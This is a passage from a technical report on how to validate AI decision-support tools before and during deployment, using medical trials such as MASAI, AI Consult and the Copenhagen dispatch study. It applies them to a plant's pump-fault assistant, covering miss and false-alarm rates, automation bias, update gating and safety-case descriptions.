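| **Small supervised live use** | Also the screen, user training and procedures | A few users, with extra checks | Errors, agreement, and changes to the work | Rare errors and the effect on outcomes |
| **Comparative trial** | Also the trial plan | Users in one group only | Difference in outcomes between groups | Effects at other sites and with later versions |

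*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of models that simulate how patients' conditions develop, calls for staged studies of this kind before such models influence care. It also says researchers should decide beforehand what would make them stop.

### Retrospective tests and RISED

In a retrospective test, engineers run the frozen assistant on records they held back from its developers. They should hold back all the records from some pumps, and preferably the most recent months, since the assistant will be used on future records. The test is cheap and can be large, but if anyone adjusts the assistant after seeing the results, the same records can no longer test it independently.

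The RISED framework from Bellibatlu and colleagues adds five checks that an evaluator can run on held-back records before deployment:

- **Reliability:** how often a flag changes when the same facts reach the model in a slightly different form. The default limit is 5% of patients.
- **Inclusivity:** whether the model works equally well for different groups. The AUROC of the best and worst groups may differ by up to 0.05.
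- **Sensitivity:** how many flags change when the threshold moves. The limit is 10%. This is unrelated to the usual meaning of sensitivity.
- **Equity:** whether scores follow an independent measure of patients' needs. This check is informative only and can't block deployment.
- **Deployability:** whether the model runs fast enough and gives consistent explanations.

For the main measures of reliability, inclusivity and sensitivity, a model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Bellibatlu and colleagues trained the same type of model on several public health datasets and obtained these results, among others.

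| Dataset | Test cases | AUROC | Flags changed by altered inputs | AUROC gap between groups | Flags changed by moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart disease, 1989** | 61 | 0.867 | 7.8% (inconclusive) | 0.118 (inconclusive) | 34.4% (fail) |
| **Diabetic inpatients, 1999–2008** | 19,899 | 0.636 | 0.04% (pass) | 0.262 (fail) | 49.1% (fail) |
| **Diabetes survey, 2023** | 5,423 | 0.839 | 1.7% (pass) | 0.183 (fail) | 32.5% (fail) |
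| **Heart disease survey, 2024** | 1,950 | 0.836 | 1.1% (pass) | 0.328 (fail) | 22.5% (fail) |
| **Diabetes survey with lab tests, 2021–2023** | 820 | 0.964 | 2.7% (pass) | 0.075 (inconclusive) | 9.8% (inconclusive) |

Moving the threshold changed 64.2% of flags on another dataset, a 2024 telephone survey that no longer asked about blood pressure and cholesterol.

The gaps between groups are worrying because a hospital that looked only at an overall AUROC of 0.84 would have missed them. The threshold failures are less informative because the test moves the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which few hospitals would do. On the artificial patients, the largest change was 19.9%, which counted as a failure, but moving the threshold by 0.05 changed only about 2% of flags.

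RISED's pass-or-fail checks don't measure miss rates or false-positive rates, so a model could pass RISED and still miss half its cases. But its rule for inconclusive results would work well for error rates. If a plant can accept a miss rate of up to 15%, two misses in 20 faults would be inconclusive. Ten in 100 would also be inconclusive, because the interval reaches 18%. Ten in 200 would pass, with an interval from about 2% to 9%.

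### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the assistant runs on live data but operators don't see its output. Testers can find out whether sensor readings arrive late, in the wrong units or with gaps that the tidy historical records didn't have. They can also test the assistant at the site's real base rate of failures. Because no operator acts on the alerts, the alerts can't prevent the failures that the testers are trying to count.

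To find misses, testers still have to check records without an alert. The plant can't check all 9,415 of these in the original example. Suppose it inspects a random 300 and finds no faults. By the zero-miss formula, up to 1% of the unflagged records, or about 94, could be faulty. The assistant caught 90 faults, so its miss rate could be as high as 51%. Engineers could find misses faster by inspecting more of the records that scored just below the threshold, provided they also sample some low-scoring records and correct for the uneven sampling.

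The plant also needs a rule for when a tester should tell the operators about an alert, even though the trial is meant to be silent. If an alert suggests that a cooling pump may be about to fail, the tester can warn the operators, have the bearing examined and record the result as part of the trial.

*The silent trial*, a paper on using this stage to bring hospital AI from development into care, recommends having enough patients to finish the trial in a reasonable time, close cooperation between clinicians and researchers, and a clinical expert to champion the project. Its model was built to detect kidney obstruction in ultrasound images. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, which, as they acknowledge, also depends on the patient's wishes and the surgeon's judgement. They also treated repeated scans of the same kidney as independent. Running a model silently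 therefore doesn't fix a weak reference standard or make related cases independent.

Published silent trials don't always give both error rates. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, covering 1,052 admissions. Its listed measures include sensitivity and precision but not specificity, so a reader would need the base rate to work out how often the model raised false alarms. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* reports a one-month silent trial of HemaGuide, which recommends treatment for blood cancers. HemaGuide agreed with the hospital's specialists in 53 of 64 cases, or 82.8%. This agreement rate doesn't show who was right in the other 11 cases.

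The PROVE-AI study is a better model for reporting, although it wasn't purely silent, because dermatologists also made judgements after seeing the algorithm's score. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that researchers tested a melanoma algorithm on 603 skin lesions from 435 people, using a threshold set beforehand to aim for 95% sensitivity. The algorithm caught 96.8% of the 95 melanomas, missing three. Its specificity was 37.4%, meaning it wrongly flagged about 318 of the 508 other lesions, so only about 22% of its positive results were melanomas.

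The sample size again matters more for the miss rate. Three misses in 95 are compatible with a miss rate from about 0.7% to 9%, while the false-positive rate is between about 58% and 67%. Some lesions came from the same person, so these ranges may be somewhat too narrow. Because 96% of participants were White, the study provides little evidence about the algorithm's errors on darker skin.

### Small supervised live use and DECIDE-AI

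Once operators act on the alerts, the failure log no longer reliably shows which alerts were right. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses the same problem in medicine. It adds that many monitoring methods were designed for systems whose starting performance is known exactly, while a machine-learning model's performance usually has to be estimated. A plant that skips the silent trial therefore loses its best chance to measure the starting error rate before operators' responses affect the log.

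Small-scale live use is meant to reveal problems that can't occur until people are involved. An operator may misread the screen, or an alert may arrive during a shift change. The plant continues its existing inspections during this stage so that they can catch what the assistant misses.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, covers early live studies of decision-support systems in medicine. It came out of a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries, and has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, reproduce the full list. Among other things, it asks researchers to report:

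- the version of the system, its inputs, and how they handled missing or poor data;
- what the users saw, what training they had, and who made the final decision;
- how they defined and looked for significant errors;
- how often errors occurred, their apparent causes, whether anyone could correct them, and their possible effects on patients;
- every change to the system during the study, with its date, reason and effect on results;
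- how often users agreed with the system, and why they departed from its advice;
- how easy the system was to use, and how users improved with practice.

The item on changes is especially useful for interpreting error rates, because if the supplier replaced the model halfway through a trial, the combined miss rate doesn't describe either version. However, DECIDE-AI sets no performance threshold, so a study could follow it perfectly and report that the system was dangerous.

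Many studies leave these details out. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, and found that on average they reported 84.7% of the guideline's general items but only 30.3% of its AI-specific ones. The comparison is partly unfair to the researchers because some of the studies appeared before the guideline did. The review also counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given consent, so some studies may have had no clinicians using the system and therefore no agreement with it to report.

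A study of an AI system should report which version it tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial AI for eye images and found that only 27% reported the model version and 22% included a sample-size calculation. When a study omits the version, a hospital can't tell whether the results apply to the software it is buying.

### Comparative trials

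A comparative trial tests whether using the assistant leads to better results than not using it. The plant might use the assistant in randomly chosen weeks, then compare the weeks with and without it by how many faults went undetected until the pump failed. Random assignment should roughly even out differences in weather or workload between the two sets of weeks.

Medical researchers have standards for these trials too. SPIRIT-AI covers what the plan should contain, and CONSORT-AI covers the published report.

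These trials need even more faults than measuring the assistant alone does. Suppose operators miss 10% of faults without the assistant and 5% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the trial would need about 430 faults in each group. A single site will never collect that many, so a comparative trial would probably need many plants.

The trial measures how well the assistant and its users perform together, which can differ greatly from how well the assistant performs alone. If the trial finds no benefit, the plant still needs the assistant's own error rates to tell whether the assistant missed the faults or the operators ignored its alerts.

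### Changes that void a measured rate

All these results describe one version in one setting. Some later changes require a new trial, while others need only a new calculation.

| Change | What happens to the measured rates |
|---|---|
| **Retrained or replaced model** | Neither rate can be assumed to hold |
| **New threshold** | Both rates change, but engineers can recalculate them if they kept the scores and the known answers |
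| **New sensors, units or data-processing software** | Neither rate can be assumed to hold |
| **Different mix of pumps or faults** | Both rates may change, but engineers can estimate the effect if they have results for each type |
| **New screen or alert wording** | The assistant's own rates still hold, but users may respond differently |

A language model should count as a new version when its instructions are rewritten, when it is given a new set of reference documents, or when the company that hosts it updates it. A plant may not hear about the host's updates unless its contract requires notice.

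The setting can also change while the software stays the same. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) describes how, when COVID-19 arrived, a commercial sepsis model's alerts per patient rose substantially across a sample of 24 hospitals, and at least one large academic hospital switched the model off. Something similar could happen at a plant after a change of fuel, operating schedule or maintenance contractor. The plant should decide in advance which events will trigger a new test, since a manager who has come to depend on the assistant may be reluctant to order one.

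Testing an update can take less work than testing the first version. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 pump records and inspect only the pumps on which the versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 40 pumps, and inspection finds faults in six. If the new version caught five of those faults and the old one caught the sixth, the new version misses four fewer faults than the old one. The engineers can learn this without inspecting the other 9,960 pumps. But if nobody has measured the old version's miss rate, the new version's is still unknown.

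### How AEGIS decides whether to release an update

American and European rules allow makers of medical AI to plan some updates in advance. Under the FDA's scheme, a maker describes the permitted changes and the tests they must pass. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make changes within it without applying again. In scenario-based tests described by the NHS, monitoring a device in use worked well alongside such a plan. The monitoring could trigger a planned update and show whether the device still worked afterwards.

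The rules leave the pass marks to the maker. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for making each release decision with three sets of data. The training set grows as new cases arrive. The "golden" set stays the same, and developers never use it for training or tuning. The "drifting" set holds the newest cases, which developers use to test the current model before adding them to the training set.

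AEGIS then sorts each new version into one of four categories:

- **Reject:** performance on the golden set, or any safety measure, is below a fixed minimum.
- **Clinical review:** performance is only just above the minimum, or has fallen too far below a fixed reference level.
- **Conditional approval:** the new data have shifted slightly, or a score for fairness and similar qualities is too low. The new version then needs closer monitoring.
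- **Approve:** performance is close to the reference level and no worse than the previous version's, and the other checks are satisfactory.

The fixed reference level prevents a slow decline. Suppose a plant accepts any update that catches at most one percentage point fewer faults than the previous version. After ten updates, an assistant that once caught 90% of faults could be catching 80%, although every update passed. With a fixed reference of 90% and a tolerance of three points, the plant would reject any update that caught less than 87%.

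A separate alarm covers the version already in use, so an update can be approved while the alarm sounds. In that case, the old model needs replacing and the new one is ready. The most serious combination is an alarm and a rejected update, because then no acceptable version exists and the plant would have to go back to working without the assistant.

Afdideh and colleagues tried the procedure on a public sepsis dataset of 20,336 patients from one hospital, reserving 4,067 of them for the golden set. Of 11 successive versions, AEGIS approved eight, approved one conditionally, sent one for clinical review and rejected the last. The rejected version caught only 42.8% of sepsis cases, below the minimum of 65%. The alarm for the released version sounded at the same time.

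The demonstration shows that the procedure can produce all four decisions, but not that its thresholds are safe. Afdideh and colleagues call them illustrative, and a minimum of 65% would allow a model to miss about a third of sepsis cases. A plant would have to base its own minimum on the consequences of missing a fault.

It would also need enough faults in its golden set for the limits to be meaningful. With 100 faults, a three-point tolerance is only three pumps, a difference that could easily arise by chance. AEGIS allows for this by letting users compare confidence intervals instead of single figures.

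Reusing the same golden set can favour versions that score well by luck, just as picking the best of forty can. Developers also learn which changes raise the score, even if they never see the records. *BRIDGE* (2026), a proposed acceptance gate to keep out false improvements, cites earlier statistical work on reusing a test set without losing its validity. A simpler precaution is to keep a second set of faults that nobody uses until a version is about to be released, and to replace it afterwards. A site with four serious bearing faults a year would need five years to collect even 20 new ones, so it would have to share cases with other plants or update the assistant less often.

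## How the person using the system changes its error rates

Harm depends on what the assistant and the operator do together. An operator can find a fault that the assistant missed, or dismiss a correct alert. A silent trial measures only the assistant's errors, so a plant has to separately measure the errors the two make together.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose an operator working alone misses 10% of faults. After the plant introduces the assistant, the operator misses only 2% of the faults it flags. But the operator has come to rely on the assistant and looks less closely at pumps without an alert, and so misses 50% of the faults it doesn't flag. If the assistant misses a share m of all faults, the joint miss rate is:

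0.02 × (1 − m) + 0.50 × m = 0.02 + 0.48m

This is below the operator's original 10% only if m is below 0.08 ÷ 0.48, or about 17%. The results at the three threshold settings from the first example would be as follows.

| Threshold | Assistant's miss rate | Joint miss rate | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 2% | 3.0% | 10% |
| **Middle** | 10% | 6.8% | 10% |
| **High** | 30% | 16.4% | 10% |

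The same software prevents about a third of the operator's misses at the middle setting but increases them by more than half at the high one. Managers who don't know m therefore can't tell whether the assistant will make things better or worse. Even with an operator present, an unvalidated assistant can do harm if the operator checks the other pumps less carefully than before.

A small trial may leave the joint error rate uncertain. Ten misses in 100 faults are consistent with a miss rate of 5–18%, which gives a joint rate of about 4% to just over 10%.

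The break-even point also depends on how much the operator relies on the assistant.

| Operator's miss rate on unflagged faults | Assistant helps if it misses fewer than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% of faults |
| 50% | 17% of faults |
| 80% | 10% of faults |

Reliance may explain only part of the 50%. The faults the assistant misses are probably fainter than average, and the operator might have missed 30% of them anyway. To separate the two causes, engineers would have to compare how often operators miss the same faults with and without the assistant.

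Reliance can also change when the assistant is updated. Suppose an update cuts the assistant's miss rate from 10% to 5%, and operators are so impressed that they stop checking unflagged pumps. They then miss every unflagged fault, and the joint miss rate rises from 6.8% to 6.9%.

The system and operator also have a joint false-alarm rate. If the operator checks the readings and rejects 90% of the 495 false alerts in the original example, only about 50 lead to unnecessary work. The joint total also includes any healthy pumps that the operator sends for repair without an alert.

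### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it. When an assistant raises alerts, this bias mainly makes missed faults more dangerous, because the operator takes the absence of an alert to mean the pump is fine. In the example, the bias raises the 50% figure. It can also lead an operator to act on a false alert, but a technician who opens the pump will usually discover that mistake.

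Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) call the same problem "overreliance" in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, their plan for a safety case for emergency-call software. People may start to rely uncritically on technology that performs well, and could then fail to notice its failures. A long run of correct alerts can therefore increase the harm when the software next misses an emergency.

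Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many that were false or unimportant. The assistant's false alarms cause it, and it does harm when an operator ignores a real alert. In the example, alert fatigue raises the 2% figure. If fatigue made the operator miss more than 10% of flagged faults, the assistant would do more harm than good even if it flagged every fault.

*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between about 50% and 73% of medication alerts, and became less likely to accept alerts as the number grew. The review also covers SmartCDS, which predicts which shingles vaccination reminders clinicians will ignore and hides them. Hiding these reminders made no detectable difference to how many orders clinicians placed, though the study was weak. A plant should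 be careful about copying this, because software that learns which alerts operators ignore will also learn to hide real alerts if operators have been ignoring those.

A plant can't avoid both problems just by moving the threshold. Lowering it produces more false alarms and more fatigue, while raising it makes the system miss more faults, which the operator may no longer be looking for.

### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

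An older Danish trial found little benefit from software that recognized more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers using it did. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied a program that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. Every second, the program estimated the probability that the call was about a cardiac arrest, and it could alert the dispatcher when that probability passed a threshold. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests.

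| | Program | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Cardiac arrests recognised** | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| **False-positive rate** | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| **Suspected arrests that were real** | 17.8% | 55.8% |

In the trial, the researchers showed dispatchers the alert for a random half of the calls that the program had flagged. Among the confirmed cardiac arrests they analysed, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the program typically raised its alert about 20 seconds sooner.

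The two percentages are compatible with anything from about two points of harm to seven points of benefit, so they don't prove that the alerts were useless. The researchers had planned the trial around a ten-point improvement, which turned out to be impossible because dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these arrests without help.

Sujan and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the program, suggest this ceiling as one explanation. They also suggest that too many false alarms made dispatchers lose confidence in the program. Both are plausible, since 82% of the alerts in the group that saw them were false. But the trial didn't investigate the reasons, so it can't show whether better training or fewer false alarms would have helped.

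The trial also measured only half of what a joint miss rate requires, because it left out arrests that the program failed to flag. Like the 2% in the plant example, its miss rates of 6.9% with alerts and 9.5% without them apply only to flagged arrests. The researchers didn't randomise the unflagged calls, so they couldn't tell whether dispatchers who were used to alerts had become less careful when none appeared.

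The program missed 15% of arrests, and how dispatchers handled those calls could have changed the result. If the alerts really improved recognition of flagged arrests by 2.6 points, a rise of about 15 points in dispatchers' miss rate on unflagged arrests would have cancelled the gain.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Later evidence from Kenya is more encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to review each patient's record as the clinician filled it in. It showed green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their decision unchanged.

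Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians at each clinic. Clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and those without it handled 18,990. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reductions the study reports for its main period.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
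|---|---|---|---|
| **History-taking** | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| **Choice of tests** | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| **Diagnosis** | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| **Treatment** | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

These are joint error rates, which are what a clinic needs to know. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the rates themselves, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance about whether it contained an error. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may be better record-keeping. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

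The study found no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. When called about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, but only about 39% of patients answered the call. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The tool also ran silently for clinicians in the non-AI group, so Penda could calculate what their rate would have been. At first, both groups were at 35–40%, which suggests that clinicians in the AI group often didn't see the alerts or didn't act on them. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in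 the non-AI group.

The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% in the main period. In the first month, Penda was still changing the prompts and speeding up the software, so the coaching doesn't explain all of the improvement. Still, a plant that measures its joint error rate during an enthusiastic launch can't assume the rate will hold a year later, when nobody is coaching the operators.

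Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last response on diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last response on treatment was green. These percentages are shares of green visits, not of visits with errors, so they aren't the tool's miss rates. But they show that a clinician who treated green as proof of good care would often have been wrong.

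**Safety reports.** Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. The seven reports from the AI group had three kinds of cause:

- In three cases, the tool raised alerts that might have prevented or reduced the harm, but clinicians didn't see them or didn't act on them. One was the death of an infant early in the study, when red alerts weren't reliably visible.
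- In three cases, the tool didn't suggest a safer alternative. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.
- In one case, the tool couldn't have helped because of missing information in the record.

A silent trial would have counted the alerts in the first three cases as successes, even though they didn't protect the patients. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups, and staff can only report harm they notice.

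In the group without the tool, three reports involved red alerts that the software had generated but hidden from clinicians. One concerned the death of a young adult with chest pain. A silent trial needs its rule about revealing alerts for cases like this one.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial was large and long enough to count cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

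This arrangement could have raised the joint miss rate. If the software gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist would look at the image, and the low score might make that radiologist less careful. To find such misses, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

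| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and it did so, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Interval cancers were 12% lower with AI support, but this drop could be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces them. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial could estimate the difference only roughly.

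The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation because the trial's sensitivity counts only known cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, gives MASAI's detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Sensitivity with AI support is therefore 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%.

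Screening with AI support therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. The position paper argues that finding them early probably saves lives, because most were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and the trial's sensitivity figures can't separate these from the cancers for which early detection helps.

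The same paper reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. MASAI is good evidence that a carefully designed combination of people and software can match or beat the previous arrangement. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so a clinic that let the software dismiss low-scoring images by itself would need its own trial.

### How well people catch wrong outputs

A person who checks an assistant's output can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. Suppliers often answer doubts about an assistant's accuracy by pointing out that a human checks the output, but this answer depends on how well that person detects errors, so it needs to be supported by the rates of both kinds of mistake.

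*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the altered scores.

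The analysis covered 26 planted errors. Experts caught 44% of them overall and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high, which are called false positives here, and 40% of those that were too low, called false negatives. For someone looking for faults, a score that is too high is closer to a false negative. Experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

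Suppose a plant's checkers did exactly this well on the original 10,000 records, on which the assistant was wrong 505 times.

| | Checker objects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant wrong** | 222 | 283 | 505 |
| **Assistant right** | 950 | 8,545 | 9,495 |
| **Total** | 1,172 | 8,828 | 10,000 |

More than half the errors would get through, and only 19% of the objections would be justified. The low base rate of errors affects the checker the same way the low base rate of faults affects the assistant. If operators acted on every objection, they would introduce more errors than they removed.

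The experiment's percentages don't apply to pumps, because judging a lesson is subjective and 26 errors is a small number. It isn't clear whether plant operators would do better or worse than the experts. The experts had an advantage because they had already formed their own opinions, the researchers had removed errors that couldn't be checked from the video, and the AI's scores were wrong far more often than a good assistant's would be, which gave the experts more reason to be suspicious. But an engineer can resolve a doubt about a bearing by taking a measurement, which isn't possible for a video's pacing.

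Wrong scores that experts didn't object to also did less damage than the catch rates suggest, because experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They did so 17% of the time when the AI's score was right and 21% when it was wrong. A plant could get some of the same protection by having operators record their own judgement of a pump before they see the assistant's, but operators who never change their minds don't benefit from correct advice either.

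### What studies report about overrides

Under DECIDE-AI, researchers should report overrides, which are cases where the user rejects the system's advice. Naye and colleagues looked for this information in 11 studies of AI decision support in primary care, published between 2019 and 2025. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the system, overrode it or relied on it. Only two specified in advance which harms to patients to look for.

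The review didn't include AI Consult, whose "left in red" rate is close to an override rate. But that rate includes both clinicians who considered an alert and rejected it, perhaps correctly, and clinicians who never saw it, which suggests a problem with the screen or the software.

A plant also needs to know whether the rejected alerts were real. Suppose two operators each receive the original 585 alerts, of which 90 are real, and each dismisses 500.

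| | False alerts dismissed | Real alerts dismissed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First operator** | 495 | 5 | 85% |
| **Second operator** | 415 | 85 | 85% |

Two operators can override alerts at the same rate even though one is excellent and the other is dangerous. To tell them apart, engineers have to inspect some of the pumps whose alerts the operators dismissed.

Even detailed records of overrides don't measure automation bias on unflagged pumps, because there is no alert to override. Measuring it requires faults that the assistant missed, and a trial with 100 faults might contain only ten of these. If the operator also missed five of those ten, the operator's estimated miss rate on such faults would be 50%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 81%.

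Engineers could get more cases in a control-room simulator by replaying records of known faults with the alert switched off. They could run the same records with operators who don't have the assistant, to see how many misses are due to reliance on it. The faults should be rare and the sessions long, since operators who expect a hidden fault every few minutes will check far more carefully than on an ordinary night shift.

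## How to describe an unvalidated system in a safety case

Engineers at a plant that has just installed an assistant don't know its error rates or how operators will respond to its alerts, but they still have to write a safety case. They should start by describing the assistant, because people can't judge an argument about it until they agree on what they are discussing. For example, two engineers can both accept that it "finds bearing faults" when one thinks it covers pump start-ups and the other thinks it doesn't.

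### What the description should contain

Three documents from 2026 support most of the fields a description needs. Adelard's characterisation report for ONR covers the software and its surroundings, and its companion, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), covers the consequences of failure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case", which sets out the evidence for each claim that an institution uses to justify a decision. The Validity Case was written for decisions about people, such as hiring and medical care, and derives partly from an Indian Supreme Court ruling on privacy, but its questions about evidence apply equally to pumps.

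| Field | What engineers should write | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| **Version** | The model, its threshold and the software around it | Adelard's characterisation report |
| **Intended use** | What an alert means, for which equipment and over what period | Mukundan and colleagues |
| **Operating envelope** | The range of inputs and their usual mix | Adelard's characterisation report |
| **Who decides** | Who acts on an alert, and who can suspend the system | Mukundan and colleagues |
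| **Level of autonomy** | Information, advice, limited control or full autonomy | Both Adelard reports |
| **What may change** | Updates to the software and changes around it | Adelard's characterisation report; Mukundan and colleagues |
| **What counts as each error** | Exact definitions of a miss and a false alarm | Partly Adelard's characterisation report |
| **Consequence of each error** | What happens next in the plant | Adelard's route map |
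| **Detection** | Who would notice the error, and when | Adelard's route map; Mukundan and colleagues |
| **Reversal** | Whether anyone could undo the effects | Mukundan and colleagues; Adelard's route map |

None of the three documents contains the whole list. They give the least support for defining each error. Adelard says only that the acceptable level of performance may depend on the type of error. Exact definitions are still necessary, because in an earlier example, changing only the time window raised a miss rate from 10% to 50%.

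A product name such as "version 4" isn't enough to identify an assistant, because the supplier could retrain it, producing a different assistant, and keep the name. Adelard recommends controlling the training data, the test data and the training process as well as the finished model, because even presenting the training data in a different order can significantly change the result.

The operating envelope should include the usual mix of inputs as well as their limits, because a model tends to do better in conditions that were common in its training data. Suppose the supplier trained the assistant on pumps running at 30–100% load, but mostly near full load. A plant that usually runs its pumps at 35% load is within the limits, but the assistant may do worse there than the supplier reported.

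Under "who decides", engineers often write only "the operator". Adelard warns that organisations often use the person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone who takes responsibility for AI errors that are hard to spot or explain. A better entry would also state what the operator can see, how long they have to decide and whether they can switch the assistant off.

The list of possible changes should include unplanned ones, such as sensors wearing out or a plant's operating pattern shifting over several years.

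### The claims behind an alert

Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer whose software predicts whether an applicant will stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically. The employer is claiming that the software can predict who will stay, that people who leave lack diligence, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. Accurate predictions would support only the first claim.

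An alert about a pump can combine several claims in the same way:

- The readings resemble those from earlier bearing faults.
- This bearing is worn.
- Someone should take the pump out of service.

A loose sensor mounting could produce readings that resemble a bearing fault, and a worn bearing might still last until the next scheduled overhaul. The plant therefore needs separate evidence that the readings resemble earlier bearing faults, that the bearing is worn, and that it needs replacing before the overhaul. Mukundan and colleagues include claims that an interface conveys, so the wording on the screen matters too. "Replace bearing" commits the plant to all three claims, while "vibration resembles earlier bearing faults" commits it only to the first.

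An assessor of a Validity Case reaches one of four findings about each claim:

- **The claim has no clear meaning.** The institution must rewrite or withdraw it.
- **The claim is clear, but the evidence is insufficient.** The institution must get more evidence, narrow the use or not rely on the claim.
- **The evidence supports a limited use.** The institution may use the system only in that way, with monitoring.
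- **The evidence contradicts the claim.** The institution must suspend its reliance on the claim and review past decisions.

A good description of the plant's unvalidated assistant will make the claim clear, even though there isn't yet enough evidence to support it. If the description doesn't define "developing fault", the claim will be unclear, and a trial would be premature because testers wouldn't know what to count.

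Nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases improve decisions. Mukundan and colleagues say that the proposal needs testing and that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

### Four kinds of entry

Each value in the description should have a label showing where it came from. The four labels below are this report's own grouping and don't come from a published standard.

| Label | Meaning | What to write beside it |
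|---|---|---|
| **Measured in the intended setting** | Testers ran the installed version on suitable cases from this setting | Number of cases, confidence interval and date |
| **Measured elsewhere** | The figure comes from another site, version or threshold | What was different |
| **Estimated** | Someone judged or calculated the value without a test | Who did it, how, and the range |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has measured the value in the intended setting | The test that will replace the entry |

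A safety case should list an error rate as "unknown" until somebody measures it in the intended setting. Results from other sites and experts' estimates can appear beside that entry, labeled as such, but they don't replace it. This rule is stricter than the one for many other values, which can be estimates. For example, engineers may have a good idea of how many bearings wear out each year.

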